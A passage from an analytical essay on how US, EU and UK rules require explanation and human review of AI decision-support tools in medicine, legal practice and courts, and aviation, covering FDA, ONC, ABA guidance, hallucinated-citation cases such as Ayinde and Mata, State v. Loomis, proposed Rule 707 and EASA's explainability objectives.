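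The FDA's reasoning is based partly on automation bias, which it expressly defines to include errors of both omission and commission. The AI Act's definition is less clear on this point. The agency argues that the bias grows in urgent situations because people cannot adequately consider other information. Its only cited source for this is a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support.

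The argument is plausible, but it applies to any hurried decision, and the FDA looks at a tool's intended use. In the agency's examples of exempt software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". A clinic that allows thirty seconds per prescription does not meet that expectation, but its workload would not normally turn an exempt tool into a device. The exemption does not require the clinic to give clinicians enough time.

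### Explanation as a way out of regulation

The four criteria are law, but the guidance that lists the disclosures is not binding, so a developer may enable independent review in some other way. Developers generally decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, without asking the FDA first.

US device law has no general requirement that medical AI be explainable, but the quality of a tool's explanations helps determine whether the FDA regulates it. A developer that cannot explain its software's recommendations, or prefers not to, can still sell the software as a device if it meets the requirements for devices. In the EU, by contrast, Article 13 of the AI Act will add a transparency requirement to the existing rules for high-risk medical software.

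The American approach rewards disclosure, which makes good sense for a simple tool based on published guidelines because a doctor can check the tool's advice against them. But an exempt tool can go on sale without anyone outside the company confirming that the disclosed basis is accurate or that clinicians can use it.

AI tools that are regulated as medical devices face requirements that depend on their risk. Many need FDA clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new type of low- or moderate-risk device can go through a separate classification process, while the highest-risk devices need full approval based on evidence that they are safe and effective. Manufacturers must also run a quality management system, provide adequate labelling and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

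Clinicians get some information from a device's labelling. For software that flags urgent scans for radiologists, for example, federal regulations require the labelling to describe the intended patients and users, the situations in which the software may fail and the results of performance testing. No general device rule requires software to give a reason for each output. A sepsis alarm can be lawful without giving reasons if there is good enough evidence that it is safe and effective. Lack and colleagues recommend something close to this.

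### The disappearing rule on source attributes

A separate federal rule requires disclosure about predictive tools in electronic health records, whether or not the tools are medical devices. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for health records software. Certification is voluntary, but according to the National Law Review, more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

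Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes them as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People often call this set of facts a "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label in a letter to the agency. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

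These requirements are about to end. ONC proposed removing them as part of a plan to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), cuts only 14 criteria but keeps the proposed AI changes. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the source attributes for predictive tools, the risk management requirements and the duty to keep both up to date. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the federal audit office. Until then, the old requirements formally remain in force.

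According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. At the proposal stage, the agency had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Most public comments on the model cards opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the cards' main readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, not bedside clinicians.

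The commenters have the better argument. Low use at the bedside is a good reason to stop showing busy doctors 31 facts, but it is little evidence of how useful those facts are to a committee that has to choose a tool and later check whether it performs as promised. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system may well get it, but a small practice has much less bargaining power.

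Nonalgorithmic also concludes that the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal minimum for tools outside FDA device review, which slightly overstates the gap. A clinical tool that relies on the Cures Act exemption must still enable independent review, and the FDA's list of recommended disclosures overlaps with the source attributes on intended use, data and validation. But the FDA does not recommend disclosing who paid for the tool or how the developer will monitor it, and a developer that relies on the exemption does not have to show the agency its disclosures in advance.

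### The nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, the term covers both software and non-automated tools, such as a flowchart that staff use for triage.

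The rule requires hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A hospital would almost certainly find that the anticoagulant tool does, because age is a standard factor in estimating stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, and one widely used score also adds a point for women. Using these factors may be medically justified, but the hospital has to know that the tool uses them. Losing the source attributes will make that harder, since they include information about such inputs.

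This duty can lead a hospital to ask useful questions about a tool, but it does not give doctors or patients an explanation of a particular recommendation. It also does not address a tool that is equally wrong for everyone.

Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* describes the government's enforcement plans as unclear after policy changes and a reorganisation of the responsible department. A federal court has since struck down the gender-identity provisions of the 2024 rule, but HHS (2026), the federal health department, says the core protections remain in effect. The duty concerning decision support tools does not depend on the provisions the court struck down, so it presumably still applies.

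### State laws that require a clinician's review

Several states require a qualified person to review an AI tool's output. The best-known of these laws, California's SB 1120, has been in force since January 2025 and governs health insurers, not the doctors who treat patients. Insurers may use AI when they review whether treatment is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide to deny, delay or modify care on that ground.

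SB 1120 also requires the reviewer to consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The AI tool may not base its determination solely on group data. The law therefore requires more than a human signature, because a reviewer who looks only at the software's output has not complied. However, it sets no minimum review time, and noncompliance may be difficult to prove if insurers issue denials very quickly. Arizona similarly requires an insurer's medical director to personally review a denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent medical judgement.

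Texas regulates treating clinicians directly through SB 1188, passed in 2025. They may use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations based on a patient's record if they review all the records the AI creates and tell patients they are using it. A Texas doctor using the anticoagulant tool would have to tell patients about it, but would not have to explain how the software reached its advice. Illinois goes further in mental health care, where a 2025 law prohibits AI from generating treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

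When generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, California's AB 3030 requires the clinic to add a notice unless a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. Like the FDA exemption, this exception is based on the assumption that a professional has really checked the content.

### Malpractice and AI advice

Malpractice law applies to the doctor whether or not the AI tool legally counts as a medical device. The rules vary by state, but a patient must generally show that the doctor failed to meet the standard of care and that this failure caused harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in similar circumstances. Courts have decided very few cases about AI advice, so lawyers reason from older principles.

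*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen, examines the legal consequences when doctors accept or reject different kinds of AI advice. It concludes that liability depends mainly on whether the treatment met the standard of care, not on whether the doctor agreed with the AI. A doctor who gives standard treatment is usually protected, even if the AI recommended something unusual that would have worked better, while one who follows unusual advice risks liability if it harms the patient. Price, Gerke and Cohen worried that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. They also expected the standard of care to change as the technology spread.

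Jurors may consider whether a doctor followed an AI's advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice and whose decision then harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not provide similar protection.

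A later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), found that participants were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it than if the AI had missed it too. The participants read short scenarios online rather than hearing several days of expert testimony as a jury might, but the results suggest that an override can look worse in hindsight than it should under the law. Doctors who believe this have a reason to follow the tool when they are unsure.

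In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised that doctors should be able to give a rationale for following an AI recommendation and should document their reasons for departing from one. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. In California, since January 2026, people who develop or use AI cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

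If the doctor who prescribed the anticoagulant knew that the patient often skipped tablets, the normal kidney result would be a weak defence. A competent doctor would be expected to consider this, whatever the tool recommended. A doctor who chooses another drug should note the reason in the patient's record, where the next clinician will find it and the tool may be able to use it.

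## What must lawyers and judges be able to check and explain?

Lawyers who use AI must verify what goes to a client or a court, and judges who use it must give their own reasons for a decision. Neither duty requires them to explain how the model works. A lawyer who has read every case cited in an AI-drafted argument can meet the duty while knowing little about the software. Judges must explain why one side won, however well they understand the software.

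### The lawyer's duty to verify

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion interprets the ABA's model rules of professional conduct, which bind lawyers only in the form their own state has adopted. Its main points about checking AI output concern competence, candour and supervision.

To be competent, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but doesn't need technical expertise. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate, they may not need to read every contract.

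Lawyers have less scope to check only a sample of an AI tool's output when they use it in a court filing. Before filing anything, they must review the tool's analysis and citations and correct any misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and failures to include controlling authority (law the court has to follow). Managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure staff receive training. Lawyers must also tell the client about the tool if its output will influence a significant decision, such as when they use it to predict the outcome of the case.

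US courts enforce these duties through older rules. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The best-known sanction came in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, where neither the judge nor the opposing lawyer could find seven of the cases that ChatGPT had generated for a filing. According to *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court ruling on the same problem, the judge in *Mata* demanded copies of the cases, and the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them. The US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

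Larger firms have made similar mistakes. In Lacey v. State Farm (2025), lawyers at K&L Gates failed to check research that someone else had sent them. When the judge questioned part of it, they removed that part and refiled the brief, which still contained half a dozen other AI errors. In February 2026, in Fletcher v. Experian, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 over invented quotations and misstatements, and indicated that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had responded more frankly. A public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin now holds more than 1,000 rulings from around the world about invented material in court filings.

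### The Ayinde case

The English ruling dealt with two cases together. In the first, a man named Ayinde challenged the London Borough of Haringey's failure to give him temporary accommodation while it reviewed a decision about his housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the law required the council to provide accommodation during a review, although the statute uses the word "may".

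The council's solicitor could not find the cases and said so. The barrister drafted the eventual reply, which a law centre sent and which referred to "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

In the second case, a man was suing Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application. Many of the real cases did not contain the quoted words or support the point they were cited for. The client had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

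The High Court held in June 2025 that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. These sources include the government's legislation database, the National Archives' judgments database and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to ensure their lawyers comply.

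The barrister denied using AI for legal research, but later accepted that AI summaries in search results might have played a part. The judges thought the barrister had either deliberately used fake citations or used AI and then untruthfully denied it, either of which would be contempt of court. They decided against contempt proceedings, partly because the barrister was so junior and partly because such proceedings could not address questions about training and supervision. They referred the barrister and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators, and warned that public criticism alone would rarely be enough.

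The barrister had argued that although the citations were wrong, the legal principles were sound and real cases supported them. The judges thought this missed the point entirely. The argument was weak in any case, because the barrister had also misstated the statute.

A tax tribunal had suggested that people could reduce the danger by telling the AI tool not to answer when unsure and by asking it about the weaknesses of their case. The High Court did not think this materially reduced the risk, and called a check against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard". The same objection applies to a display of the AI's reasoning because, however transparent it looks, it is more text from the system that the lawyer is supposed to be checking.

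The Upper Tribunal (2026), whose work includes immigration and asylum appeals, has since followed Ayinde, using it as specific guidance in a ruling on lawyers' actual or suspected use of AI. *Responsible Legal Augmentation*, a journal article on Ayinde, reads it as accepting AI assistance on condition that lawyers independently verify the output. Ahmed and Akhter report in *Managing AI at the coalface* that the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for the civil courts, has set up a working group on AI in court documents that may propose changes to the procedural rules.

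### How often legal research tools are wrong

Specialist legal research tools usually search a database of real legal texts, then have a language model write an answer from what they find. This makes invented cases rarer, but the model can still misread a real one.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), put just over 200 questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, a general model without access to a legal database. The questions covered general research, the law of particular jurisdictions and recent legal changes. Some contained a false premise, such as asking why a judge dissented in a case where that judge had joined the majority. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on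 33% and GPT-4 on 43%.

Those tests date from 2024. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a study comparing three newer legal AI tools with ChatGPT using web search and with lawyers working without AI, on about 200 US legal research questions. Graders scored accuracy, the quality of the cited authorities and whether the answer was in a suitable form. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the AI products got about four in five answers right. The specialist tools were better than ChatGPT at citing good authority.

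The two studies used different tools and scoring methods, so the difference between their results does not measure progress. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and current error rates are probably lower. The High Court's 2025 statement that freely available chatbots "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research" already looks too broad. Lawyers still have a duty to check, because even a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the average lawyer will sometimes cite a case that does not support the argument, and the lawyer who files the argument is responsible for it.

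An invented case is fairly easy to catch because a search for it finds nothing. Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for takes longer, because somebody has to read it.

### A risk score that the defendant could not examine

Judges may also receive predictions, which they cannot look up in a law report. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Prosecutors had linked a car to a shooting. Eric Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving the car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS charts that showed a high risk on every scale. The trial judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

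Loomis could see the scores and check the answers and public records behind them. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not see how the software weighed those inputs or turned them into a score. He argued that this prevented him from challenging the assessment's scientific validity, that the score described groups of offenders instead of him, and that the tool improperly took account of his sex.

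The court upheld the sentence and did not require the company to disclose its method, but it limited how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in deciding whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must include written warnings that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders, and that its makers developed it for prison and probation decisions after sentencing.

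The court thus accepted an explanation from the judge in place of an explanation of the tool. This protects the defendant if the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case argued that the warnings were unlikely to achieve much. Judges are told to be cautious but not how far to discount the score, and most cannot evaluate the tool themselves. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked.

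A risk score can also influence the independent reasons a judge is required to give. A judge who has seen "high risk" on a chart may give an old conviction more weight than they otherwise would, then sincerely cite it as an independent factor. Nobody could detect this from the written reasons. Judges could address the problem by recording a provisional sentence before they see the score, but Loomis does not require it.

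### Reasons that are the judge's own

Judges' duty to give reasons predates AI decision support. In English v Emery Reimbold & Strick (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that a judgment must show the parties and any appeal court why the judge reached the decision, though the judge need not address every argument. US federal judges must state their findings of fact and conclusions of law after a civil trial without a jury, and must give reasons in open court for a criminal sentence.

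Even without AI, it can be hard to tell whether the reasons in a judgment are the judge's own. In Crinion v IG Markets (2013), a judge had copied about 94% of a judgment from one side's written submissions. The Court of Appeal strongly criticised the practice but dismissed the appeal because it was satisfied that the judge had considered the issues. Likewise, when a judge adopts an AI draft, the text is no longer good evidence that the judge thought carefully about the case, even if the judge did so and agreed with every line.

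Judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name, under guidance first issued in December 2023 and updated in April and October 2025. According to the guidance, AI can help with tasks such as summarising a document. The April version described AI tools as a poor way to research new information that the judge cannot verify, but possibly useful as a reminder of "material you would recognise as correct". Judges generally do not have to disclose their preparatory work, but one tax judge, Christopher McNall, did so in VP Evans v HMRC (2025). He explained that he had used AI to summarise the documents in a procedural dispute and that the decision was his own.

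In the United States, two federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. The judges later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk the AI search engine Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Also in July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance cautioning against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and telling users to verify its output independently. California's Standard 10.80, in effect since September 2025, advises judges who use generative AI in their decision-making to take reasonable steps to verify the material and to consider disclosing its use if anything they release to the public includes AI content.

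None of this guidance requires judges to explain the model. In the EU, many of the same tools will fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. These rules mainly bind the provider and the court as an organisation, and leave the content of a judgment to national law.

### Evidence that comes from AI

Courts do ask for something closer to an explanation of the software when a party offers its output as evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied, and this includes testimony from an expert who relies on AI. The rules are less clear if the party calls no expert. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an article abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant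 as the perpetrator.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to the output itself. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes for the federal courts, released the proposal for comment in August 2025. Some commenters saw no need for the rule yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said prosecutors were already presenting AI evidence without experts. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Department of Justice believed Rule 702 already covered the matter.

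In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but decided not to move it forward. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under its explanatory note, if nobody can explain a system's results, a court should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the system to be reliable. The party could overcome this with expert evidence about how developers trained the system and validation studies that show a low error rate. This is a sensible compromise because it treats an explanation as one way to establish reliability and does not accept a fluent account from the model in place of test results.

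The rule may never take effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the courts need it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the earliest possible effective date more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the judiciary adopted the rule, it would not help a defendant like Loomis, because the federal rules of evidence do not bind state courts and mostly do not apply at sentencing.

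### Why a legal argument is easier to check than medical advice

Suppose a client wants to sue a builder over a leaking roof, and an AI tool advises that there is still time. It cites a statute that sets a six-year limit and an appeal decision about when the six years begin. The lawyer looks up both and finds that they support the argument. The argument is no weaker if the model reached its answer in some other way, perhaps because most similar questions in its training data had the same answer.

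A binding precedent is itself part of the law, so a lawyer who confirms what the court decided, and that the decision still stands, has confirmed the legal rule. Medical sources cannot settle a question in quite this way, because a clinical trial is evidence of how a drug affects people, and a particular patient may respond differently. A displayed legal argument can be useful even if it is not faithful to the model's reasoning, because the lawyer can test it as supporting evidence. Researchers have studied whether physicians actually test such material.

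Some legal tools also offer a faithful explanation. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps police agencies decide whether EU law allows them to share or process personal data. The user describes the situation on a form, and the software applies rules that people have translated from the legislation into a formal language. If the rules lead to a conclusion, such as that the action is permitted or prohibited, the software displays the legal sources of the rules that produced it. If no rule settles the matter, the software asks for the missing information most likely to help. If two rules conflict, it records the conflict for an expert to resolve.

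This clarity limits the system's scope to statutes and regulations. It leaves out case law because courts rarely state the rule in a precedent in one agreed form. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody may encode a rule wrongly or forget an exception. The software would then produce a wrong answer with an explanation that accurately reflects the faulty encoding, and the user would have to read the legislation to notice the error.

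Looking things up also works only for checking legal arguments. If a tool gives the roof claim a 70% chance of success, or a defendant a high risk of reoffending, a lawyer or judge can't check that prediction against a statute or judgment. They need to know how the tool performed on similar cases.

### What a citation check misses

Even a perfect check of the roof argument covers only the sources that the tool cited. A higher court may have narrowed the precedent last year. The client may also have signed a contract with a two-year deadline and forgotten to send it to the lawyer. Like the missed tablets in the anticoagulant case, the contract would then be missing from the software's input. In either situation, the statute and the appeal decision would still be real and support the argument as the tool presented it.

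A citator, a database that lists later decisions citing a given case, should show that the precedent has been narrowed. It may not show a separate line of cases that reaches a different result without citing the precedent. A lawyer might learn of the contract by asking the client about other documents, but nothing in the tool's argument would prompt the lawyer to ask.

The ABA expects lawyers to correct a failure to include controlling authority, and its model rules require them to tell the court about directly adverse controlling authority they know of, even if the other side has not mentioned it. Lawyers have to search independently to find what a tool has left out, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

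Litigation has a protection that a clinic lacks, because the other side has every reason to look for the missing case. In Ayinde, the council's solicitor exposed the false citations. This protection is weaker if both sides use the same research tool or if one of them has no lawyer. It is absent when a lawyer wrongly advises that a claim is out of time and the client decides not to sue.

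## What does aviation require an AI tool to explain to pilots and controllers?

Lawyers usually have time to look up a case before relying on it, but pilots and air traffic controllers may have to act on advice within a minute. Aviation regulators therefore have to consider how much explanation a person can use in that time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees the safety of aircraft, their operators and air traffic services, writes its expectations of AI as engineering objectives. A developer seeking approval would have to show that it has met them.

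EASA's detailed objectives are still only guidance. EASA published them in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which it describes as a basis for later rules. In November 2025 it issued a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 108 obliges the Commission to take those requirements, which include Articles 13 and 14, into account when it writes certain aviation rules.

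The public could comment on the proposal until March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is meant to adapt the general framework to each field of aviation, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase running until 2027. Over the summer, EASA (2026) also consulted on Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds more AI techniques and more autonomous systems. The objectives described below come from Issue 02, which leaves large language models for later.

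### Levels of assistance

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have, and the need for explanation changes with the level.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example | Explanation for the person operating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, using information the AI has helped to gather or analyse | Better detection of nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | The person, with suggestions from the AI | Choice of a diversion route | Enough to support the person's own decision |
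| 2A | The person or the AI, under a fixed division of tasks that the person oversees | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what the AI has decided or done |
| 2B | The person and the AI, which share tasks flexibly under the person's oversight | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan |
| 3A | The AI, with a person who can step in | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the AI when necessary |
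| 3B | The AI alone | A fully autonomous flight | None, because nobody operates it |

Decision support belongs to Level 1, and a tool that recommends a course of action is at Level 1B. One example is a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps a crew compare options and identify uncertainty. Ryan reports that, according to the company, the pilot still makes the decisions and can trace the software's reasoning.

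At Level 1A, developers can follow existing rules. For large aeroplanes, these require a flight deck that helps prevent crew errors and lets the crew manage those that still happen. In 2024 EASA acknowledged that air traffic management had no equivalent rule on designing equipment around its users. The explanation objectives begin at Level 1B, and Level 2 adds objectives on how the person and the system share information and tasks.

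NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Pilots' groups have reservations about Level 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. The association and the international pilots' federation also call for explainable systems and full human control in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). The disagreement may not matter in practice for years. A flight school's head of training told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035.

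Besides classifying a component by its authority, aviation engineers grade it by how much harm its failure could do. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in components at the two highest grades used for aircraft, which cover failures that could destroy the aircraft or kill people on board. A good explanation does not lift this limit. Medical device law has no such limit, so software whose mistakes could kill a patient can be sold after a stricter assessment.

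### Explanations for investigators

EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need from those that pilots and controllers need. Engineers want to know how inputs affect outputs, where the model performs badly and whether its training data were biased, but a pilot could do very little with that information in flight.

Investigators depend on records, so under Objective EXP-09 the developer should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how people interacted with it. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself.

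During normal service, the records should let an organisation detect departures from expected behaviour and follow trends, such as a gradual change in the system's inputs. After an accident, they should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find where communication between the person and the system broke down. That may require voice recordings or images of what the person did at the workstation. On an aircraft, the memory that stores the records has to survive a crash.

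These are records of events, and they do not depend on whether the model's explanations of its own reasoning are accurate. They could show that a system received faulty radar data and that the controller accepted its advice four seconds later. Engineers would still have to work out why the model responded to the data as it did.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

EASA first asks the developer to decide how much explanation the person operating the system needs for each relevant output (EXP-10). The explanation should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11). It should also be relevant (EXP-12), meaning that the person can use it to judge whether the suggested decision or action is appropriate. A long and accurate account of the model could fail to meet this requirement.

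EASA suggests what a relevant explanation might contain:

- the goal of the suggestion;
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training;
- how the system usually reasons, or the steps and weights behind this output;
- the features of the situation that it took into account;
- any trade-off it made, for example between cost and risk;
- the sources of its data.

An explanation's level of detail should depend on the task, the person's expertise and the situation (EXP-13). A long explanation takes effort to read and may be useless in an emergency, but a very short one may not be enough for the person to understand the advice. Where the system allows it, users should be able to adjust the level of detail (EXP-14).

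EASA also lets the amount of detail in an explanation depend on how much users trust the system, because a user who trusts it may accept less. This seems backwards, since a user who trusts the tool too much is the most likely to miss a mistake. EASA (2026) itself warns, in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, that people may trust AI outputs too much or too little.

The developer also has to define when the explanation appears (EXP-15) and let the user ask for more (EXP-16). EASA does not specify the timing in seconds, but it says that explaining in real time may have no benefit in a time-critical situation, and that the explanation can come afterwards. Part of the explanation can also come long before, from what users learn about the system in training and later use to interpret its behaviour. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

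Explanations must also be valid (EXP-17). The concept paper includes suggestions for meeting the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but none for validity, the objective closest to faithfulness.

The last two objectives concern the system's limits. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and the system should monitor whether those conditions still hold and how confident it is in its output. Users need procedures for responding to the results of that monitoring (EXP-18) and information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act on it (EXP-19). Such a warning can be a single symbol on a screen, and it may be more useful than any explanation of the system's reasoning because it shows the user when to stop relying on the tool.

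### A conflict between two aircraft

In a hypothetical case, two airliners are flying at the same altitude on converging courses. The controller must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. An AI tool predicts that they will pass within 3 nautical miles of each other in four minutes, and suggests turning one of them 15 degrees to the right.

The tool is at Level 1B under EASA's definitions because the controller makes the decision and gives the instruction by radio. EASA's table lists conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2A, but there EASA presumably means a tool that can also carry out its solution.

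The controller needs to see within a few seconds which two aircraft are involved, how close they will come and when, and where the suggested turn would lead. The display should also mark any other aircraft that limits the options, and show a warning if the tool is outside its tested conditions. Nearly all of this can go on the radar picture, where the controller is already looking.

The reasons for choosing a turn over a descent, the fuel cost and the rejected alternatives can wait until the aircraft are safely apart, when the controller could ask for them. The log should record the data the tool received, its prediction and suggestion, the controller's response and the time of each. It should also include the radio exchange if investigators would need it.

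Now suppose the pilot has just told the controller by radio about a thunderstorm to the right, and the tool has no access to radio conversations. The display is accurate, but the suggestion is bad because, as in the anticoagulant case, the software never received the decisive fact. A list of data sources would reveal the gap, but nobody would read one with four minutes left. The controller has to know already from training that the tool cannot take account of anything said over the radio.

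*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence of what controllers think of such displays. Controllers were asked to think aloud while they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time, while Falcon plans the routes of several aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the "relevant" traffic, which was any other aircraft that could come too close to it. With Falcon, the display also drew the planned routes.

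The marking helped the controllers find mistakes. Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the second aircraft was only 12 knots faster, so the gap closed by one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers called this "basically nothing" and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, they could not work out why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's full plans gave them more information, but one comment was that it was "a lot to interpret".

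These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were observing rather than managing traffic. Procter and colleagues did not measure how many bad instructions the controllers would have stopped. The study does support EASA's view that more detail has drawbacks, even for experts who are not under pressure.

Researchers are also trying to meet the objective on validity. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulation of UK airspace, applies EASA's guidance to AI agents and requires them to show their plans. Evidence that these explanations are valid is meant to come from people's assessments of the planning. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies here, because a plan can seem sensible to people without reflecting how the software works. One advantage of a plan over a written reason is that anyone can compare it with what the agent does next.

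### Two responses to a lack of time

EASA expects the developer to fit the explanation to the time available and cover the rest in training and records, whereas the FDA treats a lack of time as a reason to regulate a tool.

The two agencies are partly answering different questions. The FDA has to decide whether software needs its oversight at all, whereas aviation safety rules would apply to the conflict tool however much time the controller had. But once a tool counts as a device in the US, no general rule specifies what the clinician should see. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of FDA-cleared AI devices, found that evidence on usability was limited and often showed only compliance with general human-factors standards, without specific tests of how people work with the AI. A sepsis alarm could therefore pass its review without anyone establishing what a nurse can take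 in while responding to it.

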